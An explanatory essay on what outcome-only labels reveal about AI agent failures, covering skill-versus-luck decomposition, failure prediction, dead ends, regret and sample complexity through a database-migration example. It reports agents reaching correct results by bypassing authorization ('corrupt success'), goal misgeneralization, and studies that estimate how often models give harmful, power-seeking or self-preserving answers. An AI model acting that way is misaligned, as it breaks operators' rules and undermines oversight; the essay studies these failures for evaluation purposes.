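# What outcome-only labels show, and fail to show, about why an agent goes wrong

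## What does a label on the final outcome record?

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and querying a database, and responds to the results. Developers train and test many of these agents using outcome labels. An outcome label is a single mark for the whole run, such as whether the software passed its tests or the booking was right. These labels are appealing because checking a finished product usually takes far less work than reading through everything the agent did to produce it. However, very different runs can get the same label. An agent may fail after a bad start, a bad decision or bad luck, and it may succeed after doing something it should not have been allowed to do.

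Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each step contributed to the final result. It has become harder as agents have taken on longer jobs. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, cites one set-up in which agents repairing software averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The reward in such work typically arrives only at the end.

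### Episodes and their labels

An episode is one complete run of an agent, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions recorded during it. A state is the condition of everything the agent is working on at a given moment. For a coding agent, that means the files, the installed software and the running processes. After each action, the environment changes to a new state, partly by chance. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A policy can be random, and a language model's generally is, so the same model can act differently when it faces the same screen twice.

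The starting condition is everything settled before the agent's first action: the initial state, the instructions and the configuration of the environment. It can greatly affect whether the agent succeeds. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept each task's request and hidden tests constant and changed only the state in which five coding agents began. The agents inherited work that another agent had submitted as complete, although it still failed the tests, instead of a clean copy. Success rates fell by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on tasks in code repositories and by 20.6 to 34.9 points on tasks involving a whole machine.

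The same benchmark shows how coarse an outcome label can be. A run scores 1 if its final state passes the verifier, the program that applies the hidden tests, and 0 otherwise. On the repository tasks, the median piece of inherited work already passed 98.4% of the individual tests but scored 0, the same as an empty submission would.

A process label, by contrast, marks a single step, for example as valid, invalid or unsafe. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) drew this distinction for school mathematics, where an outcome label concerns the final answer and a process label the correctness of each line of reasoning. People can supply process labels by hand, and developers also train process reward models to supply them automatically. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, defines the distinction precisely. A learner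 with outcome labels has a set of complete trajectories and one final mark for each, and process labels add a verdict on every step. An outcome-labelled record may therefore show every step of an episode without any judgement of the individual steps.

The term "process supervision" is not always used in the same way. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) use it for a numerical reward at each step, with the outcome label equal to the sum of those rewards. Each reward is therefore a share of the result, unlike a verdict such as "unsafe". A step that is forbidden but harmless can receive a bad verdict without receiving a low reward.

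### An agent that migrates databases

In an invented example, an agent moves a company's databases from an old server to a new one, and each migration is an episode. The latest backup is current in 80% of episodes and stale in the other 20%. A company rule requires the agent to check the backup before it touches any data. The agent follows this rule half the time, whether the backup is current or stale.

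If the backup is current, the migration succeeds with probability 0.95, whether or not the agent checks it. If the backup is stale, the probability is 0.9 if the agent checks, because it can then make a fresh copy, and 0.3 if it doesn't. The outcome label is 1 if the database works on the new server and 0 otherwise.

The value of a state is the expected final result from that state if the agent follows a given policy. When results are only ever 1 or 0, this is simply the probability of success. For the two starting states it comes to:

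- current backup: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.95
- stale backup: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

Across all episodes the agent therefore succeeds at a rate of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88.

Value describes a situation. To judge an action, one subtracts that value from the expected result after the action. The difference is the action's advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of state s and Q(s, a) is the expected result if the agent takes action a there and follows its policy afterwards. With a stale backup, checking has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3 and skipping has one of 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3.

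| Backup | Check | Share of episodes | Probability of success | Advantage of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | made | 40% | 0.95 | 0 |
| Current | skipped | 40% | 0.95 | 0 |
| Stale | made | 10% | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| Stale | skipped | 10% | 0.3 | −0.3 |

In every state, the advantages average to zero when weighted by how often the policy takes each action. An advantage therefore measures how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual behavior. If the agent always checked, and the backup and the migration stayed the same, the value of a stale start would be 0.9, checking would have an advantage of zero, and a lapse would have an advantage of −0.6 instead of −0.3.

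### Starting value, skill and luck

Analysts of games of chance faced the problem of separating decisions from results well before anyone trained language-model agents. In *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues describe a poker hand in which Alice holds two jacks and Bob a six and a five. The first shared cards include two more sixes, and Bob goes on to win nine small bets. Bob played better judged by the money alone, but they go through the decisions one by one and conclude that Alice outplayed him. In their analysis, she lost because of the cards, and on the last round she lost one big bet less than a player with her hand normally would.

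The mathematician Douglas Zare (2000) broke down backgammon results with the equation "Final − Initial = Net Luck + Net Skill". He applied it to a match between two programs, Jellyfish and Snowie, scored as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss and starting level at 0. Jellyfish won. Adding up how much each roll of the dice had helped or hurt gave Jellyfish an estimated +0.865 of luck, which left only +0.135 for better play. Zare warned that the estimate was still quite noisy. Even so, +0.135 is a much more modest assessment of Jellyfish's play than the +1 for winning. White and Bowling, in *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation*, use the same breakdown for poker and call the initial term "position".

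Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, carry the idea over to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. Their device is to treat the randomness of the environment as the moves of an imaginary second agent, nature. The agent acts, then nature picks the next state. Nature's moves have advantages too: the effect of a chance event is the value of the state that actually followed, minus the value one would have expected on average after that action. For an episode with a single mark at the end, the identity reads:

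**final result = value of the starting state + advantages of the agent's actions + effects of chance**

or, with B for the effect of a chance transition and a sum over all steps t,

R = V(s₀) + Σ A(sₜ, aₜ) + Σ B(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

The general version also allows for rewards along the way and for a discount on later ones. Neither changes the argument.

The identity follows from tracking the expected result through an episode. The expected result starts at V(s₀). When the agent acts, it changes to Q(s₀, a₀), and this change is the action's advantage. Chance then determines the next state, and the expected result changes to V(s₁); this change is luck. The next action changes it to Q(s₁, a₁), and so on until the episode ends, when the value of the state is the result itself, 1 or 0. When all the changes are added up, every value between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign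 as the end of one change and once with a minus sign as the start of the next, so it cancels. This is called a telescoping sum, and it equals the final result minus the starting value.

A migration with a stale backup and no check might have a 0.3 probability of success. If the first half goes well, the probability might rise to 0.5, and it reaches 1 if the migration succeeds. Luck then contributes 0.2 in the first half and 0.5 in the second. The total is 0.7 whatever the halfway probability was.

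"Skill" here means only the advantage of the actions the agent took, however it chose them. An agent that checks the backup because of a random draw inside its own policy gets the same +0.3 as one that reasoned its way there. "Luck" covers only what the environment does, so it is zero in a deterministic environment, where each action has one possible consequence. The starting value and the advantages then account for the whole result. In Pan and Schölkopf's lottery example, by contrast, two people pick their numbers and one of them wins. Every choice of numbers had the same expected payoff, so the choice has no advantage and the prize is all luck.

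Consider two migrations that both start with a stale backup and in which the agent skips the check both times. One succeeds and the other fails:

- success: 1 = 0.6 − 0.3 + 0.7
- failure: 0 = 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.3

The starting value is the same and the decision lowers it by the same amount, so the labels differ only because of chance. The labels give only the left-hand side of each line, and many other sums have the same totals. A failure with a stale backup that the agent did check is 0 = 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.9, a good decision followed by bad luck. A failure with a current backup is 0 = 0.95 + 0 − 0.95.

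The identity holds exactly for every episode, but computing its terms requires the values, which are averages over many episodes or over a model of the environment. No single label contains these values. There are also other ways to divide a total among steps.

Common training practice does not separate skill from luck. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization. It runs the agent several times on the same task, uses the average result to estimate the task's value, and credits every step in a run with that run's difference from the average (after rescaling by the spread of the group, which can be ignored here). In a large group of migrations that all start with a stale backup, the average would be 0.6. Each step of a failed run would get −0.6, and each step of a successful run would get +0.4. Even a skipped check would get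 +0.4 in a successful run, because the credit combines −0.3 of skill and +0.7 of luck. Skipped checks end in success 30% of the time, so their average credit is 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = −0.3, which correctly matches the skill part. But in the 30% of these episodes that succeed, the update pushes the agent towards skipping the check.

Comparing runs from a shared intermediate state does not remove the problem. Wang and colleagues report a simulated household task that required a cooled pot on a stove. In four runs, the agent washed the pot at the same sink, which does nothing to cool it. One run succeeded because of later actions, and the other three failed. A method that compared the final results from that state onward gave this same action a credit of 4.13 in the successful run and −0.74 in each of the others.

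### A broken rule with no effect on the result

In the cases so far, skipping the check lowered the probability of success, even in episodes that happened to succeed. When the backup is current, the probability is 0.95 whether or not the agent checks. The advantage of skipping is therefore zero, and a successful episode decomposes into 1 = 0.95 + 0 + 0.05 whether or not the agent obeyed the rule. Suppose two agents only ever meet current backups, and one always checks while the other never does. Their labels follow the same distribution, so more labelled episodes would not help to tell them apart.

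Skipping the check is a bad bet even when it turns out to be harmless, because the agent does not know whether the backup is current. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) extends the identity to agents that cannot observe the full state, by defining value and advantage relative to what the agent has observed so far. An agent that does not know the backup's age starts every episode with a value of 0.88. If it skips the check, its expected result is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.82, so skipping has an advantage of −0.06 in every episode, including those where it does no harm.

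The other terms change too. The lucky success with a stale backup becomes 1 = 0.88 − 0.06 + 0.18, and the failure becomes 0 = 0.88 − 0.06 − 0.82. The bad start now counts as luck instead of lowering the starting value, because the agent could not see it. Similarly, White and Bowling define position in poker as the value before anyone receives a card, so a poor deal counts as bad luck. Whether a stale backup is part of the start or part of the luck depends on whose knowledge the values represent.

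Despite the −0.06, the outcome label still does not work as a detector of broken rules. The whole figure comes from the one episode in five with a stale backup, so if the backup were always current, the figure would be zero even though the rule would still exist. The figure also measures only how much skipping lowers the chance of a successful migration. A company may have reasons for its rule that the success criterion leaves out, such as an auditor's requirement or the safety of some other system.

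Emadi considers processes, such as strict proofs, in which the result is correct only if every step is valid, so a success shows that all the steps were valid. In a migration, and in most of the work that companies give to agents, the result can be correct even if some steps were not. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, point out that common benchmarks give an agent that completes a task by bypassing authorization the same score as one that follows every required step. They use the term "corrupt success" for a correct end state reached by breaking a rule.

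The question of why an episode went wrong therefore combines several questions. One is which start the agent had, which is reflected in the migration example by the gap between 0.95 and 0.6. Another is which decision changed the odds, and in that example skipping the check on a stale backup changed them by −0.3. Outcome labels can help answer both questions, given enough episodes of the right kind, because both concern expected results. A different kind of question is whether a step was acceptable regardless of its effect. That depends on the rule and on what the agent did, so the answer is the same whether the skipped check ruined the migration or made no difference.

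## Can outcome labels show which starting conditions lead to failure?

Outcome labels show more about starting conditions than about decisions or luck. An evaluator can run an agent many times from the same start and count the failures without judging individual steps. The database agent's failure rate would settle at 5% with a current backup and 40% with a stale one.

Most tasks have too many possible starts to count failures from each one. A self-driving car may never meet the same road layout twice, and users rarely word a request in exactly the same way. The evaluator can instead fit a statistical model to recorded starts and their outcome labels. This model, a failure probability predictor, takes a description of a start and estimates how likely the agent is to fail from there.

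### Searching for rare failures

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, define the quantity to be estimated as

f(x) = P(c(x, Z) = 1),

where x is the start, Z stands for all the randomness in the agent and its environment, and c is 1 if the episode contains a catastrophic failure and 0 otherwise. The tester can choose x but can neither choose nor observe Z.

They wanted such a predictor because random testing takes many episodes. To be reasonably confident that an agent fails less than once in N episodes, a tester must run at least N episodes. A car maker that can accept one crash per 100 million miles would therefore have to drive at least 100 million miles to check. With a predictor, a tester could focus on the dangerous starts, but the predictor has to learn from failures, and a good agent rarely fails. One of their test agents controlled a simulated humanoid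 that had to stay upright from a random starting posture. After about 300,000 training episodes, it fell once in 110,000 episodes.

They solved this by learning from earlier versions of the same agent, which fell much more often. Training had already produced a record of starts and outcomes, so they needed no new episodes. They fitted a neural network to this record, including how far training had progressed at each episode as an input. They could then use the network to predict outcomes for the final agent.

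Learning from weaker agents' failures works only if those failures are related to the final agent's. The paper illustrates this with a case in which the failure probability is a product, g(x) × h(θ), where g measures how dangerous the starting condition x is and h measures how failure-prone the agent's version θ is. If an early version fails a thousand times as often as the final one, the network gets a thousand times as many examples of failure from which to learn g. Its estimate of h for the final agent may be far off, but this doesn't affect the tests, which depend only on how the starting conditions compare with one another.

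Each search drew a batch of random starts, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. Finding a fall by the humanoid took a median of 33 episodes, against 110,000 with random starts. In a driving simulator, where the start was the shape of the track and a failure was any collision with a wall, the median fell from 1,000 episodes to 5. Across five agents in each domain, the median reduction was 3,100-fold for the humanoid and 198-fold for driving. A simpler method, which reran the starts that had led to failures in training, needed a median of 10,000 episodes for the humanoid. It found no failures for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle those starts.

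A company can't estimate how often its agent fails from a single failure. A tester can estimate the rate by running risky starts more often than they naturally occur and giving each failure a smaller weight to compensate, a technique called importance sampling. Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate is most precise when the tester draws each start in proportion to its natural frequency times the square root of its failure probability.

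In the database example, 20% of backups are stale and 12% of migrations fail. Under the square-root rule, 41% of test episodes would start with a stale backup. Each failure with a stale backup would count as 0.48 failures and each with a current backup as 1.37, so the estimate would still average 12%, but its variance would be about a quarter lower than with random testing. Without the square root, 67% of test episodes would start with a stale backup, and the variance would be exactly the same as with random testing. The tester would see many more failures, but the few with current backups would count 2.4 times each, which would cancel the gain in precision.

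The gain is much larger when failures are rare. Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 to estimate the humanoid's true failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, and 750 instead of 11,000 for the driving agent. They also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank them. The guided tests led to a choice that was more than three times as reliable.

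The main danger is a starting condition that the predictor wrongly scores as safe. The tester will rarely run it, so with a limited number of episodes the estimated failure rate will often be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

### From simulators to language models

A language model's starting condition is usually a prompt, and the same prompt can lead to both harmless and harmful answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a given prompt produces a particular bad behavior the prompt's elicitation probability. This is the f(x) of the earlier work. They forecast how dangerous the worst prompt will be when a model receives far more prompts than its developer has tested, but they don't try to predict which prompt is dangerous.

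They first estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). A result from the statistics of extremes suggests that the highest score among n prompts should rise roughly linearly with log n. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value.

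They also tested system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, which are closer to an agent's starting condition. They generated 100,000 of them and measured how likely the model was, with each one, to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. In another experiment, they used forecasts to decide which of two models should search automatically for prompts that cause failures. The forecasts picked the better model 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the choice made a large difference. In all these tests, the later prompts came from the same source as the earlier ones, so the results don't cover users who change their behavior after release.

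One label per prompt can be very misleading about the prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word. When it answered each one 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

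Sampling 10,000 answers per prompt takes a lot of compute, so they altered each model's internal activations to make a less safe version, sampled from that, and reweighted the answers to match the original model. This gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Like the early humanoid agents, the less safe model provides failures that the original rarely produces. Here, though, the reweighting uses the known probabilities of both models, so the estimate is correct on average even if the less safe model fails in somewhat different ways, as long as it can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

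*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of even rarer events from a fixed prompt by changing the model's weights. On the simplest test events, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The researchers needed to know the true probabilities, so they used small models, and many of the events were harmless, such as the appearance of a certain word. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and puts more of the sampling effort into partial answers that look likely to end badly. Both methods keep the starting condition fixed, so they measure how dangerous it is, but finding dangerous starting conditions requires other tools.

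On long tasks, starting conditions can help predict whether an agent will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a predictor that uses only fixed properties of a software task, available before the agent starts. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, it reaches an AUROC of 0.841. AUROC is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reported scores for systems that monitor the agent as it works are in the same range.

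This makes those systems look less impressive, because some of them may mainly recognize difficult tasks. In the database example, a predictor that uses only the age of the backup would have an AUROC of 0.77, yet it would assign the same risk to every episode with a stale backup and so could not distinguish the ones that were going wrong. Such a predictor can help a company decide which tasks to give an agent, but not when to interrupt it. Deciding when to interrupt is harder. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested common measures of a model's uncertainty throughout long tasks and found them of limited use for predicting failure early.

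### The same start under different policies

The probability of failure depends on both the starting conditions and the policy. In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) run one fixed policy for a drone or a robot arm in a set of training environments and record whether each run fails. They use these labels to train a predictor that monitors the robot's sensor readings, and they prove limits on how often it will miss a failure or raise a false alarm. The limits apply to new environments of the same kind, but only for that policy.

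In the database example, the failure rate with a stale backup depends heavily on what the agent does about it:

| Agent's policy | Failures with a current backup | Failures with a stale backup | Failures overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks half the time | 5% | 40% | 12% |
| Always checks | 5% | 10% | 6% |
| Never checks | 5% | 70% | 18% |

Suppose a company has records only from the agent that never checks. They show that stale backups are dangerous for this agent, but not whether the failures are caused by the backup or the agent. Checking might reduce the failure rate from 70% to 10%, or stale backups might be so badly damaged that 70% of these migrations fail whatever the agent does. The records would look the same in both cases, no matter how many episodes the company collected.

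The recorded episodes lack coverage, meaning they don't include all the states and actions one wants to judge. An agent that checks half the time provides coverage. If its records show whether it checked, the company can compare the 10% failure rate after a check with the 70% rate without one.

Because the danger of a starting condition depends on the agent's policy, learning from weaker agents can also mislead testers. Suppose the database agent never checked early in training and always checks now. In the early records, a stale backup appears 14 times as dangerous as a current one, but for the final agent it is only twice as dangerous. A tester who applied the square-root rule to the early figures would start 48% of the tests with a stale backup, although the best share for the final agent is 26%. The estimate would still be right on average, but it would need about 18% more episodes than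 plain random testing to be equally precise.

### Starts from which no action helps

To separate a bad start from bad handling, one can ask whether any action could still prevent the failure. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a dead end as a state from which a bad outcome is certain, whatever anyone does next. The opposite is a rescue state, from which the right choices are certain to lead to a good outcome. Both definitions apply to starting states as well as later ones.

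Their method estimates two value functions, each with its own simple reward:

- Q_D gives −1 for reaching a bad outcome and 0 for everything else. With the sign reversed, Q_D(s, a) is the lowest possible probability of a bad outcome after action a in state s, assuming the best choices from then on.
- Q_R gives +1 for reaching a good outcome and 0 for everything else. Q_R(s, a) is the highest possible probability of a good outcome after that action.

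In a dead end, Q_D is −1 for every action. If every episode ends either well or badly, Q_R equals 1 + Q_D, so in theory one function would be enough. But both are estimated from limited data, and Fatemi and colleagues use each to check the other.

They also derive the security condition, a rule for avoiding dangerous actions. Under this rule, a policy should choose an action with a probability of at most 1 + Q_D(s, a). For example, if an action leads to a dead end or an immediate bad outcome 80% of the time, the policy should choose it at most 20% of the time.

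In the database example, a stale backup is not a dead end, because an agent that checks it fails only 10% of the time. Q_D is −0.1 for checking and −0.7 for skipping, so under the rule, the agent should skip at most 30% of the time. The agent breaks this rule by skipping half the time. The rule also limits checking to 90%, even though checking is always the better choice, so it is useful for ruling out bad actions but not as a complete guide to good ones.

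Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of these patients, 1,881 died, and the only outcome label for each stay was whether the patient survived. The treatment in each four-hour period was one of 25 combinations of five levels of intravenous fluids and five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure.

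The method raised a red flag when the two estimates crossed certain thresholds. A day before death, it flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who later died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Two days before death, it marked 2.7% of these patients as already in a dead end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. The estimates tended to fall sharply four to eight hours before a patient's first flag. At that point, the doctors' choices scored clearly worse than the best five of the 25 options.

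These findings are weaker evidence of real dead ends than the definition suggests. A true dead end has a Q_D of −1, but a red flag required only −0.25 or lower, which means an estimated risk of death of at least 25%. Fatemi and colleagues warn that a flag is not proof of a dead end and that nobody should use one to deny treatment. They also didn't test the method at another hospital or ask doctors to review its advice.

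Coverage is still a problem, because the definition of a dead end includes all possible actions, while the estimate comes from the actions people took. If doctors never gave a certain treatment to patients in a certain condition, the network's estimate of that treatment's effect is a guess. For the agent that never checks, the estimated value of a check would also be a guess.

### Comparing the agent with the best possible result

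Few bad starts are hopeless, so it is often more useful to ask how much better the agent could have done. Regret is the best expected result any policy could achieve from a start, minus the agent's expected result from the same start. With a stale backup, the agent that checks half the time has a regret of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and the agent that never checks has 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If stale backups were damaged beyond repair, the agent that never checks would have zero regret, because no other agent could do better.

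*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) uses regret to generate starting conditions for training. Its method, PAIRED, has an agent in training, a second agent and a program that designs environments such as mazes. The designer gets a high reward when the second agent does better than the first in the same maze. It gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail. A designer rewarded only for the first agent's failure would tend to produce impossible mazes.

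Dennis and colleagues also prove a result relevant to outcome labels. If results divide clearly into successes and failures, and some policy succeeds from every start where success is possible, then a policy that minimizes its largest regret will also succeed from every such start. Training for the best average result does not guarantee this, because an agent can get a high average while failing from a few rare starts.

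Nobody knows the best possible result, so it has to be estimated from other agents. PAIRED takes the second agent's best result over several attempts and subtracts the first agent's average. This can mislead when luck affects the results. Suppose neither agent ever checks a stale backup. After ten attempts the second agent will almost certainly have succeeded once, so its best result will be 1. Subtracting the first agent's average of 0.3 gives an estimated regret of about 0.7, whether a check would have helped or the backup was beyond repair. Comparing the two agents' averages instead gives about zero in both cases. Estimated regret can separate a bad start from bad handling only if the second agent has tried the better action.

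Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, apply the idea to goal misgeneralization, a safety problem in which an agent learns a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training. In one of their examples, a mouse should find cheese in a maze, but the cheese is usually in the top left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead. Outcome labels reveal this mistake only in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else.

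They prove that if such revealing starts are rare enough in training, an agent with the wrong goal can still have a nearly perfect average result. For example, if only 1% of the database agent's backups were stale, never checking would lower its overall success rate by just 0.6 percentage points. By contrast, an agent trained to keep its largest regret close to the minimum will do nearly as well as possible on any mixture of the same starts. This is because a search for high regret would find the revealing starts, however rare they were.

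Their experiments partly confirm this. In the cheese maze, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese away from the corner, while regret-based training needed 1% or less to produce the right one. In a harder task with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. This method estimated the best possible result in each maze from the best result so far, but the agents seldom achieved a good result by chance in the revealing mazes. When the researchers calculated the best possible result exactly, the same method worked well in every task as long as training included some revealing mazes.

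Regret has the same limitation as the advantage. When the backup is current, regret is zero whether or not the agent checks, so a search for starts with high regret would miss these episodes.

### Habits and missing records

An agent's habits can also make a harmless state look dangerous. Suppose a version of the database agent can see the backup's date and always copies current backups to folder A and stale ones to folder B. The choice of folder has no effect on the migration, but in the records, 40% of the episodes that use folder B fail, compared with 5% of those that use folder A. A predictor based on the folder would be accurate as long as the agent kept its habit. If the company then made the agent use folder B for everything, folder B's failure rate would fall to 12%.

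Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding and show that it can mislead agents themselves. In their main example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and has to reach the goal of the same color at the other end. During training, it settles on one path for green and another for purple. It then no longer needs to remember the signal, because its position indicates which one it saw. When the researchers add ice that pushes the agent from one path to the other, it can no longer choose the right goal.

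Their formal definition compares the reward that usually follows when the agent is in a certain position with the reward that would follow if someone placed it there regardless of how the episode began. When the agent reaches the green goal by following its habits, the reward is always +1, but if someone puts it there, the reward is +1 or −1, depending on the signal. If the two rewards differ, the policy has created a link between position and reward that is not causal.

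More varied experience reduces the problem. Agents that learned only from their current policy lost the ability to cope with the ice as their behavior became more fixed. Agents that also learned from a large store of older episodes kept that ability, but a store one tenth the size was not enough in the same maze. Making 20% of the agent's actions random helped in this maze but failed in another. All the tests used very simple mazes, so they show that policy confounding can happen but not how common it is in agents that do real work.

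A related problem arises when the records omit a starting condition. Suppose the agent sees the backup's date and checks only stale backups, but the company's records don't include the date. Episodes with a check fail 10% of the time and those without one 5%, so checking appears to double the risk. In fact, it reduces the risk with a stale backup from 70% to 10%. The sepsis study may have the same problem, because doctors may treat patients more aggressively for reasons missing from the data. Fatemi and colleagues point out that survivors and non-survivors looked very similar before their first flag, but this comparison covers only what the hospital recorded.

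For language models, even the exact wording of a request may be an important starting condition. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without changing their meaning. For one request to Phi-4, the most dangerous of 25 rewordings raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. In a record that kept only the topic of each request, these wordings would count as the same starting condition.

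Randomness in the agent's decisions can partly make up for missing records. The original database agent's choice to check does not depend on the backup's age. Even if the company never recorded the age, it would find that 6% of episodes with a check fail, compared with 18% of those without one. This 12-percentage-point difference is the true average effect of checking. But the company could not tell that the whole effect comes from the one episode in five that starts with a stale backup.

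## How many labelled episodes does it take to find the step that mattered?

In the database example, a company could learn that the backup check matters from only about 255 episodes, half of them with a check. The gap of 12 percentage points between the failure rates with and without it would then be three times its standard error, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it.

This case is easy because the company already suspects the check and has only one decision to examine. An agent that repairs software may take 64 turns, any of which could be the one that mattered, and later turns can undo or spoil earlier work.

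The number of episodes needed depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a better policy can ignore every step that barely affects the result, but someone who wants to know whether a particular step was faulty can't. This difference explains much of the apparent conflict between recent theoretical results. Some show that outcome labels are nearly as good as step rewards, and others show that they require exponentially many episodes.

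### Working out step rewards from totals

Jia and colleagues consider how to learn a good policy from a fixed set of recorded episodes, each H steps long. They assume that every action in every state has a reward and that the outcome label is the sum of the rewards in the episode, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The recordings include all the states and actions but only the total reward. A success label fits this description if every step but the last has a reward of zero.

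Their method first estimates the missing step rewards. From a set ℛ of candidate reward functions, it picks the one whose totals come closest to the recorded ones:

r̂ = the r in ℛ that minimizes Σ (r(τ) − R)²

Here τ is a trajectory, R is its label, r(τ) is the sum of the candidate's rewards along it, and the outer sum runs over the recorded episodes. Estimating rewards this way is like working out prices from receipts that list the items but give only the total. The learner estimates the rewards from half of the episodes, fills in those estimates in the other half, and passes the filled-in episodes to any standard method that expects a reward at each step.

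The danger is that the estimated rewards may fit the recorded agent's totals but not those of a new policy that makes different choices. This is where coverage comes in. One way to measure it is to compare whole trajectories, by taking the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the new policy and its probability under the recorded one. The other is to compare single steps:

C = the largest value, over all states s and actions a, of P(new policy reaches s and takes a) / P(recorded policy reaches s and takes a)

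If the recorded database agent checks half the time and the new one always checks, C is 1/0.5 = 2. If the agents made 20 such decisions in a row, none of which affected the next state, the ratio for whole trajectories would be 2²⁰, or about a million, while C would still be 2. If the recorded agent never checked, both C and the trajectory ratio would be infinite.

Jia and colleagues prove that the smaller measure, C, is the one that counts. With n episodes, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of any policy is at most a constant times

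H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|ℛ|/δ) / n),

where |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions. For a given accuracy, the number of episodes therefore grows no faster than C × H³. Doubling the length of the episodes multiplies it by at most eight. If the recorded agent checked only 1% of the time, C would be 100 instead of 2, and the bound would require 50 times as many episodes.

This is surprising, because errors in the estimated rewards can cancel out. The estimates could be 0.3 too high for one step and 0.3 too low for a later one, and the total would still fit. A new policy might then take the first step but not the second, and the errors would no longer cancel.

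The proof rules this out with the Markov property, which says that what happens next depends only on the current state, not on how the agent got there. So if the recorded episodes often reach a state by several routes, they combine every route into it with every route out. If the errors on the way in differed between routes, no set of errors on the way out could cancel them all, and some totals would not fit. The errors before the state must therefore be about the same on every route, and so must the errors after it. The recorded policy rarely visits states where this fails, and the new policy visits them at most C times as often, so most of its episodes have accurate totals.

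The argument requires different routes to meet in the same state. When a language model writes text, the state usually contains everything written so far, so once two routes diverge they never meet again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C is then essentially as large as the ratio for whole trajectories. Agents that work with files and databases are an intermediate case. Two command sequences can leave the same files on disk, but the model's transcripts still differ. The theorem is therefore encouraging for such agents only if a learner can condense the transcript into something that recurs.

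The guarantee also covers only the totals. Different step rewards can fit the same totals, so a low estimated reward doesn't prove that a step was bad.

### The extra cost of longer episodes

The H³ in this bound is an upper limit, so it doesn't show how many more episodes are needed with totals than with step rewards. Ren and Xie (2026) calculate the difference in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* Each step's reward is between 0 and 1, so the total can be as high as H. Their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best one after about C × H⁴/ε² episodes, where C measures how well the records cover the best policy. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the H⁴/ε², apart from constants and logarithms. For records with a reward at every step, the corresponding lower limit, from earlier work, is H³/ε². Having only the total therefore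 multiplies the number of episodes needed by roughly H, which is 64 for an episode of 64 steps.

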